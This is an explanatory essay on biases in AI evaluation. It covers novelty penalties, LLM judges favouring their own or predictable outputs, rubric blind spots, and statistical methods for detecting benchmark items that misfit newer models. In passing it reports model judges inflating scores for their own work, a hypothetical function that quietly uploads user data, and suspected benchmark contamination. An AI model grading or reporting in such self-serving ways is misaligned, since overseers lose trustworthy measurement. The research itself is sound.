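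The invented interest rate is worse than it looks because the user bears the result. The user may plan a retirement around the figure, while the model loses nothing if it is wrong. In the airline case, the customer benefits and the airline may lose, but the loss is hard to see in a single conversation. On one United route, The Points Guy found basic economy for $119, standard economy for $159 and the later switch for $45. A passenger who switches pays $164 in total, so the airline loses nothing on that sale. But suppose travellers who would have bought the $159 ticket learn about the switch, buy the $119 one instead, and upgrade only if their plans change. If a fifth of them upgrade, the airline earns an average of $119 + 0.2 × $45 = $128 from each. An airline might accept this to attract more customers, or raise the price of switching. Knowing who gains and who loses doesn't determine whose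 interests the agent should put first.

The last question requires a decision, not a guess about past intentions. An evaluator could send the author a short description of the behaviour, without naming the model or saying how the decision would affect its score. The description has to cover the whole sequence of actions, because an airline might welcome a customer who upgrades and stays in economy but object to one who then returns to basic economy. Asking other models is no substitute for asking the author. When Mowshowitz put the case to several models, Opus 4.5 leaned towards helping the customer, while Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 sided with the airline.

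Real airlines can answer this question, and their answers may differ. United sells the upgrade, while American Airlines' *Basic Economy* states that customers can't change these tickets, with some exceptions. The airline in the benchmark is fictional, so only the benchmark's authors can answer for it. If they never considered the upgrade, their answer will be a new rule. They can fairly apply it to later models, but it isn't evidence that Opus 4.5 broke the old rule.

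## Why evaluators dismiss forms they do not recognise

The airline task's answer key failed the cabin upgrade automatically because its designers had listed only one correct outcome. A person or a model judge could notice that an unexpected answer is good, but may still mark it down. More information can help if the grader doesn't understand the answer, but not if the grader dislikes it.

### How scientists score novel proposals

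Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. Applicants submitted 150 short proposals for research on endocrine (hormone-related) disease. The researchers recruited 142 scientists from the school, about a third of whom had published on these diseases, and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each, which produced 2,130 scores. The reviewers rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or what other reviewers thought.

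A professional librarian labelled each proposal with keywords from a standard medical list. To measure how close a proposal was to a reviewer's field, the researchers compared its keywords with those of the reviewer's publications. To measure novelty, they calculated the share of its keyword pairs that had not appeared together in any earlier article in PubMed, a database of about 21 million articles. For example, a proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so if 6 of them are new, the share is 9%.

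Reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own work. The closest proposals scored 0.86 points lower than the most distant ones, after the researchers adjusted for proposal quality and reviewer generosity. Because they had assigned the proposals at random, distance from a reviewer's own work probably caused the difference.

Novel proposals also received lower scores. The estimated gap between the least and the most novel was 2.67 points, about as large as the standard deviation of all scores (2.6). Scores rose slightly with novelty among the less novel proposals, but the most novel fifth accounted for most of the penalty.

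The evidence for the novelty penalty is weaker than the evidence about distance, because nobody can assign novelty to a proposal at random. Boudreau and colleagues instead adjusted for the proposal's topic, its author's publication record and features such as the number of figures. They had this information for only 689 of the scores, or roughly 50 proposals at about 14 reviewers each. Without adjustment, the gap was 0.25 points with a standard error of 0.20, so it could easily be zero. The researchers reply that the penalty generally grew as they adjusted for more differences, whereas one would expect it to shrink if hidden differences had created it. They also acknowledge that very novel proposals may really have had worse prospects.

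### Disliking novelty and lacking the knowledge to judge it

A reviewer might mark down an unfamiliar idea because it is new, or because they don't know enough to see its merit. In the grant experiment, scientists from outside the field gave higher scores than specialists did. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that specialists notice more of a proposal's flaws. Ignorance of the field therefore can't explain why novel proposals scored badly.

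But even a specialist has little experience with an idea that nobody has tried. The researchers found that novel proposals got lower scores on average, but that their scores were no more spread out. If reviewers were merely unsure about new ideas, some would guess too high and others too low, which would widen the spread without changing the average. The researchers think reviewers interpret a new idea using knowledge that fits older ones, and so misread it in a consistent direction. A general reluctance to bet on unknown odds would also lower the average, and the experiment doesn't clearly separate the two explanations. It also doesn't show whether specialists penalise novelty more than outsiders do, because the estimated difference was small and its standard error was more than a full point.

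Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo (2010), in *The Bias Against Creativity*, looked for dislike more directly. They had 70 students write an essay arguing that every problem has only one correct solution, and another 70 argue that every problem has more than one. All the students then rated the creativity of the same invention, a running shoe that uses nanotechnology to adjust the thickness of its fabric, cool the foot and reduce blisters. On a seven-point scale, the first group gave it an average of 5.06 and the second group 5.76.

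When asked directly, both groups expressed similar attitudes to creativity. The researchers also gave them an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories. Somebody who sorts faster when words like "novel" share a key with words like "poison" than with words like "sunshine" may associate novelty with bad things. On this test, the "only one solution" group leaned slightly against creativity relative to practicality, and the other group leaned towards it. The researchers found a similar difference in a separate experiment with 73 people, where they created uncertainty by telling some participants they might win money in a random lottery.

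The results support a link between wanting certainty and undervaluing a creative idea, but hidden dislike explains little of it. When Mueller and colleagues took the implicit test into account, the difference in ratings between the groups shrank only from 0.64 to 0.56 points, about an eighth. The students also rated only one invention, with no ordinary product for comparison, so those who had argued for one correct solution may have become stricter about everything. And they rated how creative the shoe was, not whether a company should make it, so the experiment did not measure whether people would reject the idea.

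A rubric with a reference answer could put graders in a similar frame of mind by presenting one solution as correct. This is speculation, and in most proof-grading tests, reference solutions made model judges more accurate. Evaluators could distinguish between the two explanations by supplying the missing knowledge, for example by telling a grader that a proof-checking program has accepted an unfamiliar proof. If the score rises, the grader probably lacked the knowledge to judge the proof. If it stays low, the grader may dislike the method, or the rubric may require something the proof doesn't contain.

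### Anthropocentric bias

Graders of AI models face a further kind of unfamiliarity, because a model may do a task in a way that no person would. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that researchers sometimes hold models to human standards without a good reason for using those standards. Their argument has five premises:

1. Performance is how well a system does on a task. Competence is its capacity to do well under ideal conditions.
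2. Either can occur without the other. A student who cheats can pass without knowing the subject, and a student who panics can fail despite knowing it.
3. Researchers often doubt that a model's success shows competence, but they rarely doubt that its failure shows a lack of competence.
4. Treating successes and failures differently requires a justification. Without one, it is a bias.
5. Competence depends on how general and flexible a system's method is, and not on whether people use the same method.

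Millière and Rathkopf use the first four premises to warn against auxiliary oversight, their term for assuming that a failure always shows a missing competence. They use the fifth to warn against mechanistic chauvinism, the treatment of any substantially non-human method as evidence that the model has no real competence, however well it performs. The third premise is an observation about the field, and they don't count the studies it describes.

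Auxiliary factors are obstacles that lie outside the competence being tested. In one experiment, Hu and Frank studied whether language models can distinguish the grammatical "every child has studied" from the ungrammatical "every child have studied". Asking a model which sentence is better also tests its ability to answer questions about grammar. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences, the results were often better. In earlier work, people had outperformed models on sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as the people or better.

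It can be hard to decide which obstacles are auxiliary to the ability being tested. Lewis and Mitchell tested models on puzzles in which one string of letters changes and the solver has to change another string in the same way. The models did well with the normal alphabet and worse with a shuffled one, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly. With enough ingenuity, one could excuse almost any failure this way. A fair test is to remove the supposed obstacle, for instance by giving the model a tool for counting, and see whether it then succeeds.

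Millière and Rathkopf illustrate mechanistic chauvinism with addition. Suppose a model has learned a general procedure for adding numbers that differs from the one people use. If the procedure works on new numbers, the model can add, and the difference doesn't matter. A model that only looks up memorised sums can't add in this sense, because it can't handle a sum it hasn't memorised.

Their example also suggests the objection that an odd method is sometimes good evidence of shallow ability. A table of all sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries. A model that uses it would get full marks on a test of such sums and fail at 100 + 1. An evaluator who saw the table would be right to doubt the perfect score even before seeing that failure. If most strange methods researchers have examined turned out to be shortcuts, the next one deserves some suspicion too.

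This objection is sound, but it supports only a provisional judgement. Millière and Rathkopf agree that a lookup table isn't competence, and they want evidence of whether a system is using a table or a general method. Testing it on a few sums with larger numbers would provide better evidence than the method's strangeness. Suspicion matters most when no such test is available or nobody runs one.

Millière and Rathkopf accept measuring models against people as a starting point for research, but not as a requirement. The comparison may seem right because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking that uses language, and models learn from human writing. But if the definition of a competence included the physical way humans carry it out, no computer could ever have it, and testing for it would be pointless.

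A rubric can unintentionally require a human method. A criterion such as "writes down the digit to carry" makes sense if a teacher wants to know whether pupils have learned column addition. But if the rubric is meant to measure the ability to add, the same criterion wrongly fails anyone who can add but uses a method without that step.

### Model judges and predictable text

A model judge might be expected to accept unfamiliar forms more readily than people do, but it has preferences of its own. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, first reported in 2024 that model judges tend to favour text they find predictable. They measured predictability by perplexity:

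perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

Here n is the number of tokens in the text, and each p is the probability the judge assigned to a token given the tokens before it. Perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of one half and 4 if every token has a probability of one quarter, so lower perplexity means more predictable text.

Chatbot Arena is a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people compared answers from two models. One study had eight of those models judge the same pairs and measured how often each judge agreed with the human choice when one of the answers was its own. GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time when people preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. People preferred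 GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own.

Part of the gap could arise without any bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of the comparisons it judged. The remaining 12% probably include many close calls and some human mistakes, and even a fair judge would agree with people less often on those. The bias also varied between models, and three of the eight judges slightly underrated their own answers.

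To find out why judges might favour their own answers, Wataoka and colleagues compared pairs of answers with similar differences in perplexity. Most of the judges they could test preferred the more predictable (lower-perplexity) answer, and four of the six did so more strongly than people. When the difference in perplexity was the same, most judges were about as likely to choose their own answer as another model's. The researchers concluded that judges favour their own writing because it is familiar to them. They could not calculate perplexity for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest bias, so this explanation is untested for that model.

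Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a similar pattern among related models. They used judges and answers from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi), and no judge saw an answer it had written. To separate favouritism from answer quality, they compared how different judges rated the same family's answers. Every family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from judges in that family than from other judges.

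Judges also found answers from their own model family easier to predict. They typically assigned each token a probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for answers from other families. When Awuni and colleagues included this difference in their statistical model, the estimated effect of belonging to the same family fell by 61%. Being from the same family had multiplied the odds of a judge favouring an answer by about 1.35, and this factor fell to 1.12. The remaining effect was still statistically significant.

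Neither study proves that predictability causes higher scores. Good answers may also be more predictable, and models from one family may share standards of quality as well as writing habits. The comparison with human choices makes it less likely that quality alone explains the higher scores. Awuni and colleagues recommend a better experiment, which would change how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same. For instance, researchers could write one correct explanation in both common and unusual wording, then compare the scores.

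### Self-preference with explicit criteria

Rubrics might reduce this bias, because a criterion such as "contains no commas" leaves little room for taste. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this with 12 model judges on two benchmarks where a program can check every criterion. IFEval consists of requests with precise instructions, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems with unit tests. The judges decided whether each output met each criterion, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the program's.

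The measure of bias is a ratio. The numerator is the share of failed criteria that the judge wrongly marked as passed in its own outputs. The denominator is the average of that share for outputs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, even if the judge is lenient with all models.

GPT-5 had the highest ratio on LiveCodeBench. It wrongly passed 128 (38%) of the 337 unit tests its own programs had failed. For unrelated models the average was 1.9%, which gives a ratio of about 20. Most of the other judges also favoured their own programs, though usually by much less. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above 1 after allowing for chance.

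One explanation that doesn't involve bias is that a strong model makes subtle mistakes, which are hard for any judge to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped programs by how hard the 12 judges together had found them to assess, and compared programs within each group. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups, though it fell to zero in the easiest. GPT-5 may also repeat its mistakes, for example by misreading a problem in the same way when it writes a program and when it judges that program. This would produce the same ratio even if GPT-5 had no preference for its own style.

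The researchers also tested whether predictability could explain self-preference in the nine judges for which they could measure it. They divided the outputs each judge saw into four groups by perplexity and calculated the ratio within each group. Only the most predictable group contained enough of the judges' own outputs for a reliable comparison.

| Benchmark | Self-preference ratio among the most predictable outputs | 95% confidence interval |
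|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.10 to 2.61 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.06 |
| IFEval | 0.94 | 0.89 to 1.03 |

Self-preference remained on programming problems after controlling for predictability, but it was absent on IFEval and tiny on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that judges score against human-written criteria. The control is coarse, so a judge's own outputs may still be more predictable than others in the same group, and predictability could explain some of the remaining self-preference.

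Judges may also favour work because they recognise it as their own. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that judges correctly identified as their own and 0.72 for those they failed to recognise. But a judge might recognise its own writing because it finds the writing predictable, so recognition and familiarity overlap as explanations. These results and the 61% reduction in the study of model families suggest that familiarity accounts for much of the favouritism but probably not all of it.

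The bias can be large enough to change a ranking. On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than its general leniency would explain, measured against a majority vote of five judges. Some other judges underrated their own medical answers. A majority vote from judges of different model families reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. On LiveCodeBench, it reduced the ratio for GPT-5's programs from about 20 to about 4.

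These studies show that judges favour certain kinds of text, but they don't measure how many valid answers judges reject for being strange. If the preference for predictable text is general, an old judge would give lower marks to a new model that writes differently from earlier ones, even when its answers are equally good.

### How criteria narrow attention

A grader with no preference about style can still overlook what is unusual in a piece of work, because they are looking for what the criteria list. Chen and colleagues attribute the idea of this criteria gap bias to a study by Li and colleagues, who regard it as an unavoidable result of listing the dimensions of quality.

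In the prompt that Pombal and colleagues used for HealthBench, the judge reads the conversation and a single criterion, then returns an explanation and a verdict of true or false. If the criterion describes a fault, such as being too wordy, the judge must report whether the answer has that fault, not whether the answer is good. This prevents a common confusion, because "true" is then a bad result. It also gives the judge no legitimate way to include its overall impression in the score. A program adds up the verdicts, and nobody has to read the explanations.

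So if a judge noticed that the median function uploads the user's list, and said so in an explanation, the function would still get full marks. The judge would be in the same position as Sadler's university markers.

Chen and colleagues report that rubrics make judges more accurate on ordinary samples but less accurate on adversarial ones. This would make sense if criteria narrow attention, since a misleading answer can meet the listed criteria and still be bad in some other way. The effect on honest but unusual work is less clear. An answer with an unlisted merit will get no credit for it, but a clear list could also protect strange work from a grader's dislike. For example, if the only question is whether a function returns 5.5 for the four numbers, a grader can't easily deduct marks for its odd style.

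Adding more criteria reduces the gap but creates more opportunities for what Li and colleagues call "criteria entanglement", in which a judgement on one criterion influences the judgement on another. Showing the judge one criterion at a time might avoid this, but Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference on IFEval was slightly higher with single criteria than with the whole list. They suggest that a narrow question makes it easier for a judge to excuse a failure in its own work.

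All this assumes that judges follow the criteria they receive, which researchers can test by reversing a rubric and seeing whether the verdicts reverse too. If a judge follows its rubric, making the judge more knowledgeable or less biased will not help with merits or faults the rubric doesn't list. Somebody has to change the rubric or give the judge a way to report what the rubric leaves out.

### When suspicion is reasonable

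Suspicion of unusual work can be a sensible response to experience. Millière and Rathkopf define a bias as reasoning without adequate justification, and a poor track record for unusual work justifies suspicion of it. If 95 of the last 100 strange proofs were wrong, a grader has good reason to expect the next one to be wrong. The same defence may apply to the grant reviewers if very novel proposals usually fail, and to model judges if unpredictable text is usually bad.

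Suppose a grader reads proofs that use an unfamiliar method. It finds no mistake in 90% of the valid ones, because it sometimes objects to a correct step. It also finds no mistake in 30% of the invalid ones, because unfamiliar errors are hard to spot. Let v be the share of unusual proofs that are valid. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a proof is valid when the grader has found no mistake in it is

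P(valid | no mistake found) = 0.9v / (0.9v + 0.3(1 − v))

The table applies this to 1,000 unusual proofs.

| Share of unusual proofs that are valid | Valid, no mistake found | Invalid, no mistake found | Chance that a proof with no mistake found is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 285 | 14% |
| 25% | 225 | 225 | 50% |
| 50% | 450 | 150 | 75% |
| 80% | 720 | 60 | 92% |

When only 5% of unusual proofs are valid, a proof in which the grader finds no mistake is still probably invalid, and the grader is right to reject it. When 25% are valid, such a proof is as likely to be valid as not. When half are valid, rejecting it is wrong three times out of four. The grader's skill is the same in all three cases, so rejecting these proofs stops being reasonable only because more of them are valid.

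The right policy also depends on the cost of each error. If p is the chance that a proof is valid, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)a, where a is the cost of a false acceptance. Rejecting it has an expected cost of pr, where r is the cost of a false rejection. Accepting is therefore better when

p > a / (a + r)

If a false acceptance and a false rejection are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a false acceptance is nine times as bad, as it might be for software that controls a medical device, the threshold is 90%. A grader with the same skill should then remain suspicious of unusual outputs until 75% of them are valid.

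Better checking can make an unusual proof credible even when most unusual proofs are invalid. Suppose a more careful grader still passes 90% of valid proofs but only 3% of invalid ones. Even if just 5% of unusual proofs are valid, one that passes has a 61% chance of being valid. An unusual form is therefore a good reason to examine work more closely, but a reason to reject it outright only when closer examination is impossible or impractical.

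Outright rejection is especially harmful when the evaluation is meant to compare models. Suppose two models each write 100 unusual proofs, and 5 of the first model's proofs are valid, compared with 60 of the second's. A grader that rejects all unusual proofs gives both models zero. This policy may have been accurate for the earlier models that produced most unusual proofs, but here it hides the difference the evaluation was supposed to measure.

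The defence of suspicion therefore depends on an up-to-date estimate of v, which evaluators often won't have. Models' rapidly improving olympiad results suggest that old estimates are too low, but those results cover all kinds of proof, so they don't show how v has changed. A grader that rejects every unusual proof also records no successes among them, so its results will seem to confirm the old estimate. Somebody has to check a few of the rejected proofs by other means. If only 5% were valid, a random sample of 20 would contain one valid proof on average, and the chance of finding ten or more would be less than one in ten million.

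## Statistical signs that a rubric works differently for new models

Experts can check only a small share of a model's outputs, and existing scores can help evaluators choose which ones. An evaluation usually produces a table with a row for each model and a column for each item, where an item is anything the rubric scores separately, such as a question, a unit test or a criterion. Psychologists use tables like this to test whether an exam works the same way for different groups of people, and the same methods can compare older models with newer ones. These methods require the result on every item, but many developers publish only totals. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing item-level results as well.

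### Equal ability, equal chances

A test has measurement invariance if test-takers with the same level of the construct have the same distribution of scores, whatever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, which first appeared in 2025, use the formal condition that William Meredith stated in 1993:

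F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the item scores, ξ the construct, y a particular level of the construct, g the group and F the distribution of scores. In other words, if you know how well a model can program, learning whether it is old or new shouldn't change the scores you expect.

The condition allows the two groups to have different averages, since newer models should score higher if they program better. It fails when an old and a new model program equally well but have different chances of passing, for example because a unit test accepts "5.5" but rejects "11/2", which only newer models print.

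Nobody can observe a construct directly, so researchers test the condition through a model of how scores depend on it. The simplest is a straight line for each item i:

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

Here α_i is the baseline, λ_i is the factor loading, or how steeply the score rises with the construct, and ε_i is noise. Researchers fit the line to each group separately and compare the results. If newer models have a lower baseline, they lose marks at every level of ability. If they have a lower loading, the item is a weaker sign of their ability.

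Survey researchers disagree about how strictly to require invariance, as Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) explain in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values. Some think full invariance is too strict a requirement for comparing countries, while others reply that violations distort the conclusions. The index of human values behind GYROval doesn't meet the condition across countries. For an AI rubric, the size of a violation matters as much as its presence, because a small one may leave a ranking of models unchanged.

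### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

Personality questionnaires are the clearest case of invariance failing between people and language models. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that models often agree with both "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted". People's answers vary along five largely separate traits, the Big Five, but the models' answers did not separate clearly into these traits.

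In their later paper, Sühr and colleagues compare how strongly one statement, in which respondents say whether they are inventive and find clever ways to do things, loads on open-mindedness. The loading was 0.60 among 470 people and 0.25 across 100 runs of GPT-4. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains, which was 36% for people and about 6% for GPT-4. The comparison is imperfect because 100 runs of one model are not like 100 different people. The researchers also had to leave out 18 of the 60 statements because GPT-4 never varied its answers to them.

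Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, avoided this problem by treating 56 different models as 56 respondents. They used a 300-statement questionnaire that 20,993 people had also answered. Some statements are forward-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates more of the trait (such as "I worry about things" for neuroticism), and others are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates less of it (such as "I keep my cool"). People who agree more with the first kind should agree less with the second, so respondents' average agreement with the two kinds should be negatively correlated.

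| Trait | Correlation among 56 models | Correlation among 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

Other papers, including GYROval, now repeat these correlations, but they come from Meyer and colleagues, who explain them by splitting each answer into parts:

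x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

Respondent i's answer to statement j starts from the scale's midpoint, m. The trait θ_i shifts the answer in one direction for forward-keyed statements (k_j = +1) and in the opposite direction for reverse-keyed ones (k_j = −1). The response bias b_i, a tendency towards one end of the scale, shifts both kinds in the same direction. On a scale from 1 to 5, a person who answers 4 to "I worry about things" and 2 to "I keep my cool" is one point above the midpoint in neuroticism and has no bias. A model that answers 4 to both is at the midpoint in neuroticism and has a bias of one point.

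If the trait and the bias are independent, the covariance between the two averages is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. If there are also enough statements to make the noise negligible, bias accounts for a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation between respondents, where ρ is the correlation in the table. For neuroticism, that share is 84% among models and 9% among people.

The correlations stayed between +0.55 and +0.74 after excluding the five models that gave the same answer to every statement. The ten proprietary models showed the same pattern more weakly, though ten are too few for a firm conclusion. The bias ran in both directions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain it.

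A test with no reverse-keyed statements would have hidden this. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 scales and tasks. On those with few or no reversed items, the models' answers looked highly consistent, with Cronbach's alpha (a standard measure of agreement among items) between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced ones, alpha fell to about zero or below. Rubrics for AI outputs may have a similar weakness. If every criterion describes a merit, a model judge that tends to answer "yes" will produce high and consistent scores whatever the quality of the work. Adding criteria that describe faults would reveal this tendency.

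*MindShift* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about a clinical questionnaire, the MMPI. When prompts gave large models a particular personality, the scores moved in the expected direction at least 95% of the time. The questionnaire's built-in checks for careless answers also flagged a model that had answered "true" 96% of the time. These results are good evidence that the scores respond to an instructed personality, but they don't show that differences between models without such instructions reflect personality, which is what Meyer and colleagues tested.

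Didenko and colleagues did not use reversed statements in GYROval because its items offer a choice between two reasonable actions, neither of which negates the other. Most coding tests have no natural reverse either, so evaluators need other ways to compare groups.

### When one item treats two groups differently

An item shows differential item functioning when test-takers from different groups have different chances of passing it despite equal overall ability. The Mantel-Haenszel method tests for this by sorting test-takers into bands by overall score and comparing the groups within each band. Suppose 80 older and 80 newer models take a coding test, and half of each group have low overall scores. Their results on one item are as follows.

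| Overall score | Older: pass | Older: fail | Newer: pass | Newer: fail | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 3 |
| High | 36 | 4 | 24 | 16 | 6 |

The odds of passing are the number of passes divided by the number of failures. In the low band, they are 20/20 = 1 for older models and 10/30 = 1/3 for newer ones, a ratio of 3. In the high band, they are 9 and 1.5, a ratio of 6. The method combines the bands into a common odds ratio:

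common odds ratio = Σ(A_k D_k / N_k) / Σ(B_k C_k / N_k)

In band k, A and B are the passes and failures of older models, C and D are those of newer models, and N is the total, which is 80 in each band. The numerator is 20 × 30/80 + 36 × 16/80 = 14.7, and the denominator is 20 × 10/80 + 4 × 24/80 = 3.7. The ratio is therefore about 4, which means that at the same overall score, an older model's odds of passing this item are about four times a newer model's. If the item worked the same way for both groups and the models were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 6,000. Educational testers often sort such differences into class A (negligible), class B (moderate) and class C (large). Class C begins at a ratio of about 1.9, so a ratio of 4 is well inside it.

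The bands matter because a comparison of overall pass rates can miss the problem. If the pass rates within each band stay the same, but 90 of 100 older models are in the low band and 80 of 100 newer models are in the high band, then 54 older and 53 newer models pass. The item looks equally hard for both groups, although newer models should do much better on it.

An odds ratio of 4 is a reason to inspect the item, but it doesn't show that the item is faulty. The item may reject a valid format that newer models use more often. Alternatively, the answer may have been in the older models' training data, or newer models may be worse at a programming skill that the item is right to test. These explanations call for different repairs, and somebody has to read the item and the models' answers to tell which one applies.

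The method can flag more items than are likely to be faulty. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) applied it to MMLU, a set of about 14,000 exam questions in 57 subjects. When they compared three model families with Llama models of similar ability, 43% of questions fell in class B or C for Mixtral, 45% for Solar and 30% for Yi. Human reviewers had earlier found errors in only about 6% of the questions they rechecked, so most of the flags probably reflect what each family learned in training rather than bad questions.

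Paquin and Jain also estimated how difficult each question was for 99 early models, such as Pythia and Llama 2, and for 606 later ones, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2. The correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.83, but it would have been about 0.97 if they had differed only through sampling noise. Most questions kept roughly the same difficulty rank, but some became harder or easier relative to the others. Even the later models are now old, so today's leading models may differ more.

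### Items that strong models fail

Another sign is an item's discrimination, or how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones, which can be measured without dividing them into groups. A common measure is the correlation between passing the item and the total score on all the others. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports one MMLU question with a discrimination of 0.84 and two others with values near zero or negative. Those two had low values because some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on them.

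A negative correlation between model strength and passing an item means that strong models tend to fail it and weak ones tend to pass. For instance, the correlation is −0.6 if one of five strong models passes and four of five weak ones do. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) lists four common causes: a wrong answer key, faulty grading, an ambiguous question and a question that tests something else. It also describes ambiguous items on which middling models beat both weak and strong ones, perhaps because only the strong ones notice a second reading.

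Hardy and colleagues were looking for items that work badly for every model, but an item that has stopped fitting may have worked well for years. The test that requires "5.5" could distinguish older models that program well from those that don't, and fail to do so only for newer models. If most of the models in the table are old, the test's overall discrimination will still look good. Evaluators should therefore calculate discrimination separately for recent models, once there are enough of them.

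More elaborate methods fit a curve to each item. Item response theory models the chance that a test-taker passes as a function of ability, and Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a version with four parameters per item:

P(pass) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b the item's difficulty and a its discrimination. The weakest models pass with probability c, for example by guessing, and the probability approaches d as ability increases. For a sound item, d should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. In the second case the curve falls, so more able models are less likely to match the answer key. They flagged an item if the falling curve fitted the results better.

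### How many flagged items are faulty

The best test by human experts comes from Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. They reasoned that if a total score sums up a model's ability, models that pass any one item should be more likely to pass the others. They ranked the items in nine benchmarks by how strongly they departed from this pattern, and reviewers examined the 50 most suspicious in each. The reviewers included two medical professionals, a native Thai speaker and a co-author of the safety benchmark AIR-Bench. In the benchmark where the method did best, the reviewers confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 items (84%).

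Some faults were in the grading. One GSM8K question asks for the total cost of 20 popsicles at $0.25 and 4 ice cream bars at $0.50. The grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", even though the question writes its prices in that format. An AIR-Bench prompt used "bird" as slang for a woman and asked for a story about a scheming South Asian entrepreneur. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds scored higher because they avoided the stereotype by accident.

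The 84% figure is the best of nine results, and how useful it is also depends on how many faults a random sample would contain. In GSM8K, about 30 of the first 100 questions had some fault, nearly always in the grading, so someone reading 50 questions at random would find about 15 faulty ones without any statistics.

Land and Bikel applied their method to results from 114 models on almost 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong answer key. Of all 874 flagged items, 81% had a wrong key or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of unflagged items. In one flagged item, both answers correctly gave an angle as 37 degrees, but the key marked the shorter one as better.

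However, GPT-5.4, rather than experts, made these judgements by combining the opinions of several strong models. The flags had also been raised because strong models disagreed with the answer key. If strong models share a mistake, the method would flag a correct key and GPT-5.4 might then confirm the flag. The figures from Truong and colleagues are lower but have better evidence behind them.

A much simpler method did almost as well. Land and Bikel ranked items by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key, and 91.5% of the top 200 items had a wrong key. An evaluator without a statistician could start with this ranking.

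The flagged items can also point to problems with the models. Skywork-Reward V2, a model trained to score other models' answers, agreed with the faulty keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suggest that contamination or excessive tuning to the benchmark could explain this, but they can't tell which from the scores. GPT-5.2's success on nearly impossible programming tasks raised a similar suspicion.

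An item can discriminate well between models and still be flawed. *BenchMarker* (2026) found that multiple-choice questions with shortcuts or writing flaws separated models better than questions without them, perhaps because strong models are better at exploiting the flaws.

### Changes in which items go together

Factor analysis can also reveal misfit. It groups criteria whose scores rise and fall together, and treats each group as a sign of one underlying quality, or factor. Suppose the correctness and clarity criteria form two groups among older models but only one among newer models. The clarity criteria may then no longer measure anything separate from correctness, perhaps because the judge now gives credit for clarity whenever an answer is correct.

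Such a change can also have more innocent causes. If newer models pass nearly every item, little variation remains and the correlations become unstable. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the main factor in benchmark results tends to reflect model size rather than a particular capability. Results from models of very different sizes will therefore tend to show one dominant factor, which may not appear when the models are similar in size. Evaluators who compare two generations should first check that the range of sizes is similar, or include size in the analysis, as Kearns does.

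### What the scores can't reveal

All these methods need many models that differ from one another, and few such models exist. Tests for humans often have thousands of test-takers, whereas Truong and colleagues had between 40 and 91 models per benchmark. Their method improved as they added models and developers, and they recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. When a new kind of behaviour first appears, perhaps three or four models show it, so these methods may not detect a problem until long after it begins.

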